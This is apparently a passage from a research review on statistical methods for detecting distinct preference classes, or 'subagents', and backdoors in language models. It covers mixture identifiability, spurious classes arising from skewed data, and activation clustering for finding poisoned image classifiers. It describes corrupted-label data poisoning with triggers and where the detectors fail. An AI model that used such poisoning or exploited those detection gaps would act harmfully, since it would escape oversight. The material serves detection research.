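The right-hand side also describes a single ranking where a share 2(1 − *π*) of choices are made by coin flip, regardless of the scores. A 70/30 split between opposed rankings therefore gives the same counts as one ranking with 60% of choices made by coin flip. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted has a coin-flip term, so a single component could perfectly fit the counts from two opposed classes.

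An analysis of pooled data can also find two classes but assign the wrong combination of preferences to each. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, consider four items that half of a population ranks ABCD and the other half BADC. If each observation covers only two or three of the items, the data are identical to those from a population split evenly between ABDC and BACD. The data show that half the population prefers A to B and half prefers C to D, but not whether it is the same half. This is a serious problem when searching for subagents, because a subagent is a set of preferences that go together. Unequal shares do help here, because if 60% of each population held the first ranking listed, C would beat D 60% of the time in the first population and 40% in the second.

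Li and colleagues also ran a recovery test on synthetic data. They gave each candidate answer one integer score per planted class and trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a fitting tool to work out which class had produced each ranking. Its assignments were no better than random guessing with three or four classes and two answers per ranking, but longer rankings made recovery possible.

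A single comparison provides little evidence of its class, even when the classes are known. If the scores are independent and the rankings follow them exactly, an analyst who knew all three classes would assign 58% of comparisons correctly, against 33% by guessing. The fitted model fell short of 58%, so it had failed to learn the classes. The experiment does not show whether the pairwise data were insufficient or the training got stuck at a poor solution.

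### Repeated choices in one context

Repeated choices from the same context can reveal classes that can't be detected from single choices, as they did for the cautious and hurried choosers. Suppose experimenters plant two equally common classes that choose A over B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Two choices in the same context agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for a single indifferent agent.

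Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general result for human annotators who compare pairs of answers. Single anonymous choices determine only the average preference. Two choices known to come from the same annotator also determine *τ*, the part of the disagreement that persists. To calculate *τ*, code A as +1 and B as −1, find each annotator's average answer, and take the variance of these averages across annotators. It is related to observed disagreement by

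$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where the left-hand side is the rate at which choices by different annotators disagree, minus the rate for repeated choices by the same one. For a language model, contexts take the place of annotators. In the example, choices from different contexts disagree 50% of the time and choices from the same context 18%, so *τ* is 0.64. For the indifferent agent it is 0.

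This is compatible with the theorem that single comparisons are generically enough for two rankings, because the assumptions differ. Saravanan and colleagues assume nothing about how preferences produce choices, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume the logit formula, which ties the win probabilities of different pairs together. A mixture of two logits does not in general have the form of a single logit, so a single logit's poor fit can reveal the second class. But if a single chooser's errors do not follow the logit formula, a single logit will also fit poorly, and the method may report a spurious class to account for it. Evidence from repeated choices does not depend on the formula.

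Saravanan and colleagues also consider a third explanation for an even split, that the chooser has no preference and the question forces an answer. They show that allowing abstentions reveals how common this is. Experimenters can do the same with a language model by offering it a "no preference" option in some contexts.

A positive *τ* shows that contexts differ, but not that they form two groups. The probability of choosing A might instead vary continuously across contexts. For example, it might follow a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with both parameters equal to 0.281. This distribution is U-shaped, so most contexts strongly favour one option, but in about 22% of them the probability of choosing A is between 0.25 and 0.75. It has the same mean and variance as the two-class mixture, and both are symmetrical, so choice counts cannot distinguish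 the two with up to three choices per context.

| Choices per context | Outcome | Two classes | Continuous (Beta) | One indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All agree | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.500 |
| 3 | All agree | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.250 |
| 4 | All agree | 0.656 | 0.672 | 0.125 |
| 4 | Two for each option | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.375 |
| 10 | All agree | 0.349 | 0.518 | 0.002 |
| 10 | Four to six for A | 0.013 | 0.124 | 0.656 |

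With four choices, the two descriptions differ by only 0.016 in how often all the choices agree. Using this statistic alone, an analyst would need about 3,450 contexts for the difference to equal two standard errors. Even then, the analyst would miss the difference about half the time because of random variation. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly twice as many contexts.

The frequency of two-two splits is much more informative, because they are common only when the choice is nearly even in some contexts. The gap in this statistic reaches two standard errors with about 80 contexts if there are two classes, and with about 150 if the variation is continuous. A likelihood-based method uses all the outcomes, so it need not depend on the least informative one.

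Collecting more choices per context helps even more. With ten choices per context, the share of contexts in which all the choices agree separates the two descriptions by two standard errors after about 32 contexts, or 320 choices in total. With four choices per context, the same separation on this statistic takes 13,800 choices.

### How many choices a context needs

In a context where A has probability *p*, a particular sequence of *d* choices that contains *w* choices of A has probability *p*^*w*(1 − *p*)^(*d* − *w*). Multiplying this out gives no power of *p* higher than *d*. The distribution of the data therefore depends only on the averages across contexts of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*d*, called the first *d* moments. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) uses this fact to construct populations that cannot be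 told apart, however many contexts are sampled, when each context supplies only *d* comparisons.

Even if there are two classes, two choices per context are not enough to determine their sizes. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) counts three unknowns in this case, one class size and two probabilities, but only two independent equations. In the example above, the class that favours A could govern from 39% to 61% of contexts. If it governed 40%, it would choose A 99% of the time and the other class would choose A 17% of the time. Overall, A would still be chosen half the time, and the two choices in each context would still agree 82% of the time.

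If the analyst already knows that there are no more than two classes, a third choice per context determines their sizes. A fourth also rules out every other distribution of *p*. The quantity (*p* − 0.9)²(*p* − 0.1)² is zero if *p* is 0.9 or 0.1 and positive otherwise, so its average is zero only if every context belongs to one of the two planted classes. Four choices per context are enough to determine this average because the highest power of *p* in the quantity is the fourth.

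*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that any mixture of *m* classes is identifiable with 2*m* − 1 observations per context, and that some mixtures are not identifiable with one fewer. According to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022), an analyst who doesn't know the number of classes needs 2*m* observations per context to rule out larger mixtures. For five classes, that would mean ten answers to the same yes-or-no question in every context.

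Asking different questions reduces this number. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher report that four observations per context are enough for any number of classes if the classes are linearly independent, meaning no class's answer probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. Five classes cannot meet this condition with a single yes-or-no question, but they can if each observation uses a question drawn at random from a pool of at least four. These results assume unlimited data, so a real test needs more choices than the minimum.

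Experimenters should record which context each answer came from and ask many questions in each context. Pooling the answers discards the record of their contexts. It can also distort the preferences of a merged class, because win rates do not measure average utility. Aiyer and Shao point out that the option with the higher win rate can have the lower average utility. For example, if A's utility is 2 units higher than B's in 60% of contexts and 6 units lower in the other 40%, A wins 53% of the time although B has the higher average utility.

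With a fixed budget, asking more questions per context means sampling fewer contexts, which is a problem if one class is rare. If a backdoor is active in 1% of contexts, a sample of 32 contexts has a 72% chance of missing it. Long conversations also give the active disposition more opportunity to change.

All these results assume local independence, which fails if a language model copies its earlier answers. Experimenters can prevent this by saving the conversation after its opening and sampling each answer from a fresh copy, which is impossible with human respondents. This works if the opening determines the disposition, as a backdoor trigger does. But if the model takes on a persona only as it writes its first answer, each copy may take on a different one, and two classes will then look like a single inconsistent chooser. In that case, the experimenters would have to save the conversation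 after the persona had appeared.

Researchers can check what a design can distinguish before they query a model. *Beyond Local Accuracy* does this for a reasoning test, using seven simple answering rules whose behaviour is known exactly. One rule always updates its answer correctly when someone edits the question, and the other six fail in different ways. All seven rules give the same answers on the unedited questions. The full design separates them by combining three versions of each question (the original and two kinds of edit) with two ways of reading off the answer and six ways of labelling the options, which makes 36 kinds of observation. Two well-chosen kinds are enough to distinguish the correct rule from the six faulty ones.

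The audit also included a random mixture of the correct rule and a rule that ignores edits. Even the full design could not determine the mixture's exact parameters. It distinguished the mixture from any one rule alone, but not from other mixtures that would produce the same observations. More data of the same kind would not change that, although a wider range of observations might. Experimenters can run the same check for a recovery test on a language model. Before planting anything, they can calculate what two classes, one indifferent chooser and a continuous spread would each predict for the planned questions, and add questions or repeats until the predictions differ.

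## Control data in which preferences vary continuously

A recovery test also needs control data in which preferences vary smoothly, to check that the method does not find classes where none exist. Most of the evidence on such data comes from growth mixture models, which psychologists use to sort people into classes by how a measurement, such as a reading score, changes over time.

### How one skewed population becomes two classes

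In a growth mixture model, each person has their own starting level and rate of change. These vary within a class as well as between classes, and the usual version assumes that the variation within a class is normal. Bauer and Curran (2003) simulated a single population whose measurements were not normal. *Extending Growth Mixture Models Using Continuous Non-Elliptical Distributions* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2017) reports that a model with two normal classes did better on these data than a model with one. According to Muthén's *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Bauer and Curran used samples of 200 and 600 people, with either a skewness of 1 and a kurtosis of 1 or a skewness of 1.5 and a kurtosis of 6. Skewness measures asymmetry, kurtosis measures the weight of the tails, and both are 0 for a normal distribution.

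An example with one variable shows why the second class appears. Suppose the variable has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, skewness of 1.6 and kurtosis of 4. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation is symmetrical, so it predicts too few observations far above the mean. The fitting algorithm can correct this by putting a small class in the tail. If 94.4% of people belong to a normal class with mean −0.18 and 5.6% to another with mean 3.06, each with a standard deviation of 0.67, the mixture has the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis as the variable.

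An observation at 4 is about 90 times as probable under this mixture as under the single normal curve. Two such observations improve BIC by about 18 points before the penalty for the two extra parameters, which is 13.4 points in a sample of 800. Adding the second class therefore improves BIC overall if the fit elsewhere is no worse. The mixture's shape still differs slightly from the original variable's, and a larger sample may justify a third class.

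The distribution of an AI agent's weight on safety could easily have this shape. The weight might be moderate in most conversations and much higher in a few that mention patients or children, with every level in between. An analyst who fitted normal classes would find a class that governs about 6% of contexts, and a backdoor with a rare trigger would produce the same result.

In *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020) measured how often the error occurs. They used Bauer and Curran's growth model to simulate one group of people at five points in time, then fitted models with one and two normal classes. They drew 500 samples for each condition. The table gives the share of samples in which BIC or the bootstrap likelihood ratio test wrongly chose two classes.

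| People | Normal data, BIC | Normal data, bootstrap | Skewness 1, BIC | Skewness 1, bootstrap | Skewness 1.6, BIC | Skewness 1.6, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 3% | 68% | 3% | 32% | 2% |
| 200 | 9% | 3% | 9% | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| 800 | 3% | 3% | 15% | 14% | 41% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 3% | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

BIC's mistakes disappear as the sample grows if the data are normal, but if the data are skewed, both rules are almost always wrong in the largest samples. With that much data, one normal class is detectably a poor fit, and the only alternative being tested is two classes. Skewness of 1 is common in social science data, and Guerra-Peña and colleagues remark that it would not worry most researchers. Analysts can easily collect thousands of contexts from a language model, so they will usually be working with the large samples at the bottom of this table.

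Skewed data can also produce extra classes when real classes exist. Wei and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with two skewed classes each and used BIC to select the number of normal classes. BIC selected four classes in 67 datasets and five in the other 33. In another 100 datasets, where the measurement errors were skewed instead of the growth patterns, it selected three classes 24 times, four 57 times and five 19 times. It never selected the correct number, two, in either set. A method that reports four classes in a model with one backdoor may therefore have found the backdoor and then split each of the two real classes.

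### Letting the classes be skewed

Wei and colleagues also fitted classes that could themselves be skewed and heavy-tailed, and BIC then selected two classes in every dataset. On survey data about the drinking habits of 1,151 adolescents, BIC selected more than eight normal classes but only two or three of the more flexible ones. Similarly, when Guerra-Peña and colleagues fitted classes with the skew-*t* distribution, which has extra parameters for asymmetry and heavy tails, BIC's false positive rate rounded to zero in all twelve conditions.

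But an analyst has to know which distribution to use, and choosing by BIC can lead to the wrong one. For 3,200 people and skewness of 1.6, a model with two symmetrical heavy-tailed classes had the lowest average BIC in the study (63,936). The correct model, with one skew-*t* class, scored 63,954. Guerra-Peña and colleagues simulated only one-class data, so their study does not show how often a skew-*t* model would miss a real second group by fitting both groups as one class. Missing such groups would be a serious problem in a search for rare subagents.

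The latent class logit allows less variation than any of these models because all the contexts in a class share exactly the same weights. It therefore needs several classes to describe even normally distributed weights. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) note that researchers often want to interpret such classes as literal subpopulations.

For repeated answers to one yes-or-no question, a few classes can match a continuous spread of preferences exactly. The data from *d* answers per context depend only on the first *d* moments of the choice probability, and *K* well-chosen classes can match the first 2*K* − 1 moments of any smooth distribution. Three classes are therefore enough to match any continuous spread when there are four answers per context, and six are enough when there are ten.

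The number of these classes an analyst reports depends on the sample size. For the U-shaped Beta distribution from the previous section, with four answers per context, the best two-class model chooses A with probability 0.89 in one class and 0.11 in the other. It predicts that 5.6% of contexts will split two-two, but the true figure is 9.7%. A third class removes the discrepancy and raises the log-likelihood by 0.025 per context, which outweighs the BIC penalty after about 210 contexts. An analyst with 100 contexts would usually report two classes and an analyst with 1,000 would report three, although the population contains no separate groups. If the number of reported subagents kept rising as more conversations were added, that would be a warning sign.

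### Answers that depend on one another

Lubke and Neale explain that for continuous measurements, a model with *K* latent classes implies the same pattern of covariances as a model with *K* − 1 continuous factors. A two-class model and a one-factor model therefore fit a table of correlations equally well, whichever model generated the data. An analyst who fits only class models may find too many classes.

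Local dependence, where one answer directly affects the next, can also produce correlated answers. For example, a chooser with no initial preference might become more likely to pick an option each time it picks it. It starts with a score of 0.281 for each of A and B, picks each option with probability proportional to its score, and adds 1 to the score of the option it picked. After one A, it picks A again with probability 1.281/1.562, or 0.82, and after two As, with probability 0.89.

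This scheme is called a Pólya urn, and its sequences of answers have exactly the same probabilities as those from the Beta population above. An analyst therefore cannot tell the two apart by collecting more answers in the same conversation. Sampling each answer from a fresh copy of the conversation does separate them, because the chooser then has no earlier answers to influence the next one. A control dataset should include a single chooser with such a habit as well as a continuous spread of preferences.

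### Testing one class against two

The likelihood ratio test fails in this setting even when every distribution has the shape the model assumes. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (Shi and Drton, 2024) reviews the theory. Ordinarily, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding unnecessary parameters follows a known chi-squared distribution, and the analyst rejects the simpler model if the gain is improbably large. This result assumes that the data determine every parameter when the simpler model is true, but in a mixture they do not. If the second class has a weight of zero, its mean could be anything, and if the two classes have the same mean, the weight could be anything.

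The algorithm then searches every possible position for the second class and keeps the one that fits best, which is wherever chance has produced a suitable cluster of observations. For a standard normal population and a possible second class with an unknown mean and weight, the test statistic has no limiting distribution. It grows without limit as the sample grows, but only in proportion to ln ln *n*, which is 1.9 for a thousand observations and 2.6 for a million. If the classes can also have different variances, the likelihood has no maximum, because one class can be centred on a single observation with a variance arbitrarily close to zero. With yes-or-no choices the likelihood is bounded, since probabilities never exceed 1, but the problem of the undetermined parameters remains.

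Lo, Mendell and Rubin proposed a corrected distribution for the statistic in 2001. In simulations by Guerra-Peña and colleagues, the adjusted Lo-Mendell-Rubin test wrongly found a second class in 10% to 22% of samples from one normal population, rather than the intended 5%. The bootstrap test did so in 3%. Shi and Drton warn, however, that the standard bootstrap is not always valid for irregular models.

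Shi and Drton study a safer alternative, the split likelihood ratio test. The analyst randomly splits the data into two parts and fits the two-class model to one. The analyst then divides the fitted model's likelihood on the other part by that of the best one-class model fitted to that other part. Rejecting the one-class model when twice the log of this ratio exceeds 5.99 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for any sample size. Shi and Drton prove that, in the mixture they study, the test can detect a second class about as faint as the ordinary test can, up to a constant factor, despite splitting the data.

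The guarantee applies only if the one-class model is correct. If the population is a single class with a skewed distribution, but the analyst's one-class model assumes a normal distribution, the test will correctly reject that model in a large enough sample. The analyst would be wrong to conclude from this that there are two classes.

### The case for mixture models

One of Muthén's three arguments for growth mixtures is that statistically equivalent models can be two ways of looking at the same reality. A psychologist can describe exam results with continuous abilities or with groups of similar students, and the groups may be more useful because they provide cut-offs for deciding who needs help. A developer who wanted to flag risky conversations could make the same argument. But it does not help determine whether a model contains subagents, because the definition requires preferences that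 really are distinct.

Muthén's statistical argument is that Bauer and Curran compared a two-class model with a one-class model but did not check whether the two-class model fitted the data well. When Muthén repeated the analysis, the two-class model predicted much less skewness and kurtosis than the data contained. A test based on this mismatch rejected the false two-class model every time with 600 people. With 200 people, the skewness part of the test rejected it 67% to 77% of the time. Muthén also simulated two real classes whose average starting levels were two standard deviations apart, and the skewness of the combined data was at most 0.27. Strong skewness is therefore poor evidence for two normal classes of that kind.

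The check works when a single pair of classes must reproduce the shape of the data at every time point. It would miss the single-variable example above, because two classes match the skewness and kurtosis exactly. Muthén also reports that the check lacked the power to reject two classes when the skewness was 0.1 and the kurtosis 0.5, even with 600 people. For choices, a similar check would compare how often each answer pattern occurs, such as a two-two split, with how often the fitted classes predict it.

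The third argument is that real classes should predict things outside the data used to find them. People in a high-risk class, for example, should differ in their background or go on to have different outcomes. Muthén concedes that this isn't decisive, because if risk rises smoothly along a continuum, the upper half will also have worse outcomes than the lower half. Experimenters can run a sharper test on a language model by varying a suspected trigger and seeing whether behaviour changes abruptly or gradually.

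*Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) argues that most applications of these models are unlikely to recover the real groups in a population, and that in many cases there are probably no groups to recover.

### Simulating both answers

Taxometric research, a branch of psychology that studies whether a condition such as depression is a distinct kind or a matter of degree, has a practical way to handle this dispute. Researchers simulate two sets of comparison data, one from a population with two groups and one from a population that varies continuously. Both sets match the distributions and correlations of the real data, including any skewness. The researchers then run the same analysis on the real data and both simulated sets, and check which simulated result is closer to the real one. A common index runs from 0 for a perfect match with the continuous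 data to 1 for a perfect match with the two-group data, and values near 0.5 are ambiguous.

An analyst could do the same with a language model's choices by fitting a latent class logit and a mixed logit, simulating several hundred datasets from each with the same questions and number of contexts, and counting the classes in each dataset. If the method reports two classes in 90% of the datasets from the mixed logit, finding two in the real data is no evidence of subagents. Chawla and colleagues carried out only the categorical half of this comparison. The continuous half would also help to interpret the extra components they found on factual tasks.

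### Language models trained to known weights

Unlike simulated choosers, language models do not follow equations exactly, so the control should also be built as a trained model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *Self-Interpretability* to test whether language models can report the preferences that drive their decisions. The test required models whose preferences the researchers had chosen.

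The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom shopped for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the character chose whichever option had the higher weighted total. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character and never showed either model the weights.

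Afterwards, the models made 50 new choices for each character, every one in a separate conversation at temperature 0. Logistic regression on these choices recovered weights that correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training on open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and all sizes reached a correlation of about 0.9.

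The regression used the researchers' knowledge of which character each choice belonged to, which an analyst searching for subagents would not have. Hiding that information from the analyst would turn these models into a continuous control, though nobody appears to have done this. In the proposed test, the language model would still see the character's name in its prompt, but the analyst would receive only an anonymous code for each group of 50 choices. The attributes would be rescaled and renamed 1 to 5 so that condos and refrigerators look alike. The weights fill a five-dimensional cube evenly, so a good method should not report a few distinct classes.

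A poor method could report a convincing result by cutting the cube in half along one attribute. The two groups would have average weights of +50 and −50 on that attribute and about 0 on the others, so they would look like two personas who disagree only about that attribute.

A hundred characters are, strictly speaking, a hundred classes, so experimenters should use many more to approximate a continuum. They should also train a matching model in which the characters share just two sets of weights. Both models should get the same amount of fine-tuning to make the comparison fairer, since fine-tuning can damage a model and create spurious structure. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 29% of the variance in the recovered weights unexplained. Some of this is estimation error, but some may come from preferences the model had before training, which could create clusters in the weights that nobody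 planted.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, planted preferences more precisely. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investments with a preset aversion to risk, *β*, which is the expected return the model gives up per unit of risk. They trained the model until the gap between its internal scores for the two possible answers matched the gap implied by the target *β*. One version had a target of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another had a target of 0.0045. On new choices, they recovered values of *β* of 0.000087 and 0.004560, respectively.

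The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but this is inconsistent with its standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, which put the estimates about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from their targets. The differences are small in practical terms, at 13% and 1.3%, but they matter for a recovery test because a method with enough data could detect that the planted preference differs slightly from the intended one.

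Pooling choices from the two versions would give data with two known classes, and training a series of versions with intermediate values would give data in which preferences vary continuously. Because these versions would be separate models, the result would test the statistical methods but would not show that one model can contain both dispositions.

With open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the choice probabilities directly, as Wasson and colleagues did. An analyst could do this in every context and plot the probabilities instead of asking for repeated answers. Two tight clusters would look very different from an even spread. This method works only when the model answers without reasoning first, and skewness would again be a problem if the analyst fitted normal classes to the plotted values.

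### Whether one model can have varying weights

All this assumes that preferences can vary within a single language model. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* disputes this assumption when it argues against using a mixed logit. It claims that if the model and the style of prompt stay the same, each answer is an independent draw from one distribution, and any variation is sampling noise.

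The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained are a counterexample to the general claim. Each has one fixed set of parameters but makes choices with 100 different sets of preference weights, depending on a name in the prompt. The hotel study found that describing the user as a student on a budget lowered the amounts that language models would pay for better rooms, and describing the user as a business traveller raised them. It fitted a separate logit for each such prompt, so it claims only that the weights do not vary while the prompt stays the same.

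Even that position is doubtful, because the paper's main experiments used a temperature of 0, which removes most sampling noise. A chooser with fixed weights would then pick the option with the higher utility every time, and any choice that contradicts the fitted weights must have a systematic cause. The weights may have shifted with the details of the rooms, or utility may not be a simple weighted sum.

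The study could not determine which, because it used each of its 480 room descriptions only once, in 240 separate choices. Finding out would require many different conversation openings, each followed by several hotel choices. The analyst could then fit a mixed logit and check whether the estimated spread of the weights is larger than in data simulated from a single logit. The simulation is necessary because zero is the smallest possible spread, and the usual likelihood ratio test is not valid at such a boundary.

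### How many clusters the "artificial hivemind" has

A recent dispute about language model outputs shows that clustering methods can give very different results on the same data. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They took this as a sign of an "artificial hivemind", in which different models converge on the same few ideas.

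In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 9,000 new metaphors from 15 models on 12 topics. They converted each metaphor into a vector that represents its meaning, then applied three clustering methods. A mixture model, with BIC used to choose the number of clusters, treats each cluster as a round patch on a sphere. A density method (HDBSCAN) treats clusters as crowded regions, and a spectral method treats them as parts of a network of similar answers that are weakly connected to each other. The researchers also applied all three methods to 2,150 time metaphors that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models.

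| Method | New metaphors, range over 12 topics | Original metaphors about time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 |
| Density | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral | 4–23 | 4 |

Every method found more than two clusters, except when the researchers set the density and spectral methods to be very coarse. This is good evidence against two clusters, but it doesn't establish another number, since the counts for the original metaphors range from 4 to 44. Schaeffer and colleagues rely only on the direction of the result. The mixture model's high counts probably have the same cause as the extra classes in skewed data, because an irregular cloud of points takes many round patches to cover.

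The researchers then had a language model label what each new metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers about time, and no other image appeared in more than 18.4%. They applied Chawla and colleagues' formula for the effective component count to these labels and got 6.23. When they left out answers that listed several metaphors, the river accounted for 85.1% of the remaining answers, the others were scattered over many images, and the effective count fell to 1.86. An effective count near 2 in a language model's choices could likewise come from one dominant pattern and many rare ones rather than two clusters.

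Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline behind the wider hivemind claim. Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity between two answers to the same prompt, where 1 means identical in direction, and treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Real same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. A control for subagents must likewise use the same questions, prompts and training as the model under test, and differ only in whether the preferences form separate groups.

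## Clustering the activations of poisoned image classifiers

An early recovery test of this kind comes from computer security. In 2018, researchers planted backdoors in small image classifiers and used cluster analysis to find them. An image classifier has no preferences, but the researchers knew which training images carried the trigger, so they could check every cluster against the correct answer. Like anyone searching for subagents, they had to decide whether two clusters were separate or were one cluster split in two.

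### The method

The backdoors came from data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a network learns from. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls the simplest version a corrupted-label attack. The attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them a false label. The class poisoning ratio is the poisoned share of the images with a given label. If 150 of the 1,000 images labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a sticker on them, the ratio is 15%.

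Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a poisoned network gives the same label for two different reasons. It recognises a real speed limit sign by its usual features, and the altered stop sign by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. The difference should show up in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an image. The method has six steps:

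1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Take the images with one label at a time.
4. Compress each image's activations to ten numbers, using independent component analysis.
5. Divide the images into two clusters with 2-means.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The 2-means algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It is similar to expectation-maximisation but cruder, because it assigns each image wholly to one cluster.

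Across the experiments, 2-means put poisoned images in a different cluster from legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. For handwritten digits from MNIST, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in one corner, and each poisoned digit carried the label of the next digit up. With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations classified 99.97% of images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way classified only 58.6% correctly, so the separation came mainly from the network's processing.

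### Labels that cover several kinds of image

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the method still works when the legitimate images under a label vary naturally. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 under one label and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The two clusters separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the label by digit. The method did equally well on a "warning" label that covered many traffic signs.

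Their explanation was that the network never had to distinguish 7s, 8s and 9s, so it treated them similarly. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) gives a reason to doubt this. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, in pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. A network trained on the five merged labels still separated the ten original classes in its last layer. They used 2-means to split each merged label, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting ten groups, and it identified the original classes with 93% accuracy on new images.

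Cluster analysis can therefore find real groups that nobody planted. Chen and colleagues' method probably succeeded because the planted difference was larger than the natural differences, and it could fail where the natural differences are larger.

### Deciding whether two clusters are real

The method's main weakness is that 2-means always returns two clusters, whether or not any of the data is poisoned. Detection therefore depends on the last step, for which Chen and colleagues tried three main approaches.

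One approach is to compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean labels tended to split fairly evenly, so a small cluster is suspicious. Another is the silhouette score, which for a single image is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the images in the other cluster. An image with *a* = 4 and *b* = 5 scores 0.2. The score for a label is the average over its images. A score near 1 means two tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 means that the clusters run into each other.

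The third approach, exclusionary reclassification, is to retrain the network without one of the clusters and then use the new network to classify the images left out. The reclassification score is the number of these images that get their given label, divided by the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison. The table compares clean and poisoned versions of several labels, including negative film reviews from a small text classifier.

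| Label | Smaller cluster, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Reclassification, clean | Reclassification, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 42% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 8.92 | 0 |
| Digit 2 | 43% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 8.35 | 0.01 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 | 30% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 23.74 | 0.01 |
| Speed limit signs | 37% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 | 0.13 |
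| Warning signs | 45% | 29% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 5.83 | 0 |
| Negative reviews | 44% | 9% | 0.07 | 0.30 | 315.5 | 0.01 |

The two approaches that need less computation can fail badly, as they did on warning signs. The clusters separated the poisoned signs perfectly, but the silhouette score was the same as for the clean label. The poisoned cluster held 29% of the images, about the same share as the smaller cluster for the clean merged digits. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, a standard way to compare one cluster with two, and found it "largely unsuccessful".

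Silhouette scores are hard to interpret because even a single cluster gets a positive score when 2-means cuts it in half. The score is about 0.55 for a one-dimensional normal distribution, but only 0.06 or 0.07 for a round normal cloud in ten dimensions, because distances in the other nine directions hide the effect of the cut. The activations for the clean labels in the table, which also have ten dimensions, score only slightly higher.

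Reclassification worked in every case, probably because it does not rely on the shape of the clusters. Instead, it tests whether changing the training data changes the network's behaviour. But it requires retraining the network twice for every label, and it fails if the clusters mix poisoned and clean images.

### False alarms on clean networks

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, point out that almost all studies of backdoor defences test only backdoored models and do not report false positives on clean ones. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, did test activation clustering on clean networks, and it performed badly. They trained six copies of a wide network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, and the highest silhouette score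 in each copy was between 0.35 and 0.51, compared with 0.11 on clean MNIST. Chen and colleagues had suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, which would have flagged all six as poisoned. Three other network designs trained on clean data reached 0.23 to 0.29.

Part of the gap may come from the compression step. Independent component analysis usually rescales its ten components to equal variance, which makes the cloud of activations rounder. Xiang and colleagues describe the step as principal component analysis, which ordinarily leaves the components with unequal variances. If one direction has most of the variance, a single cluster can score nearly as high as it would in one dimension.

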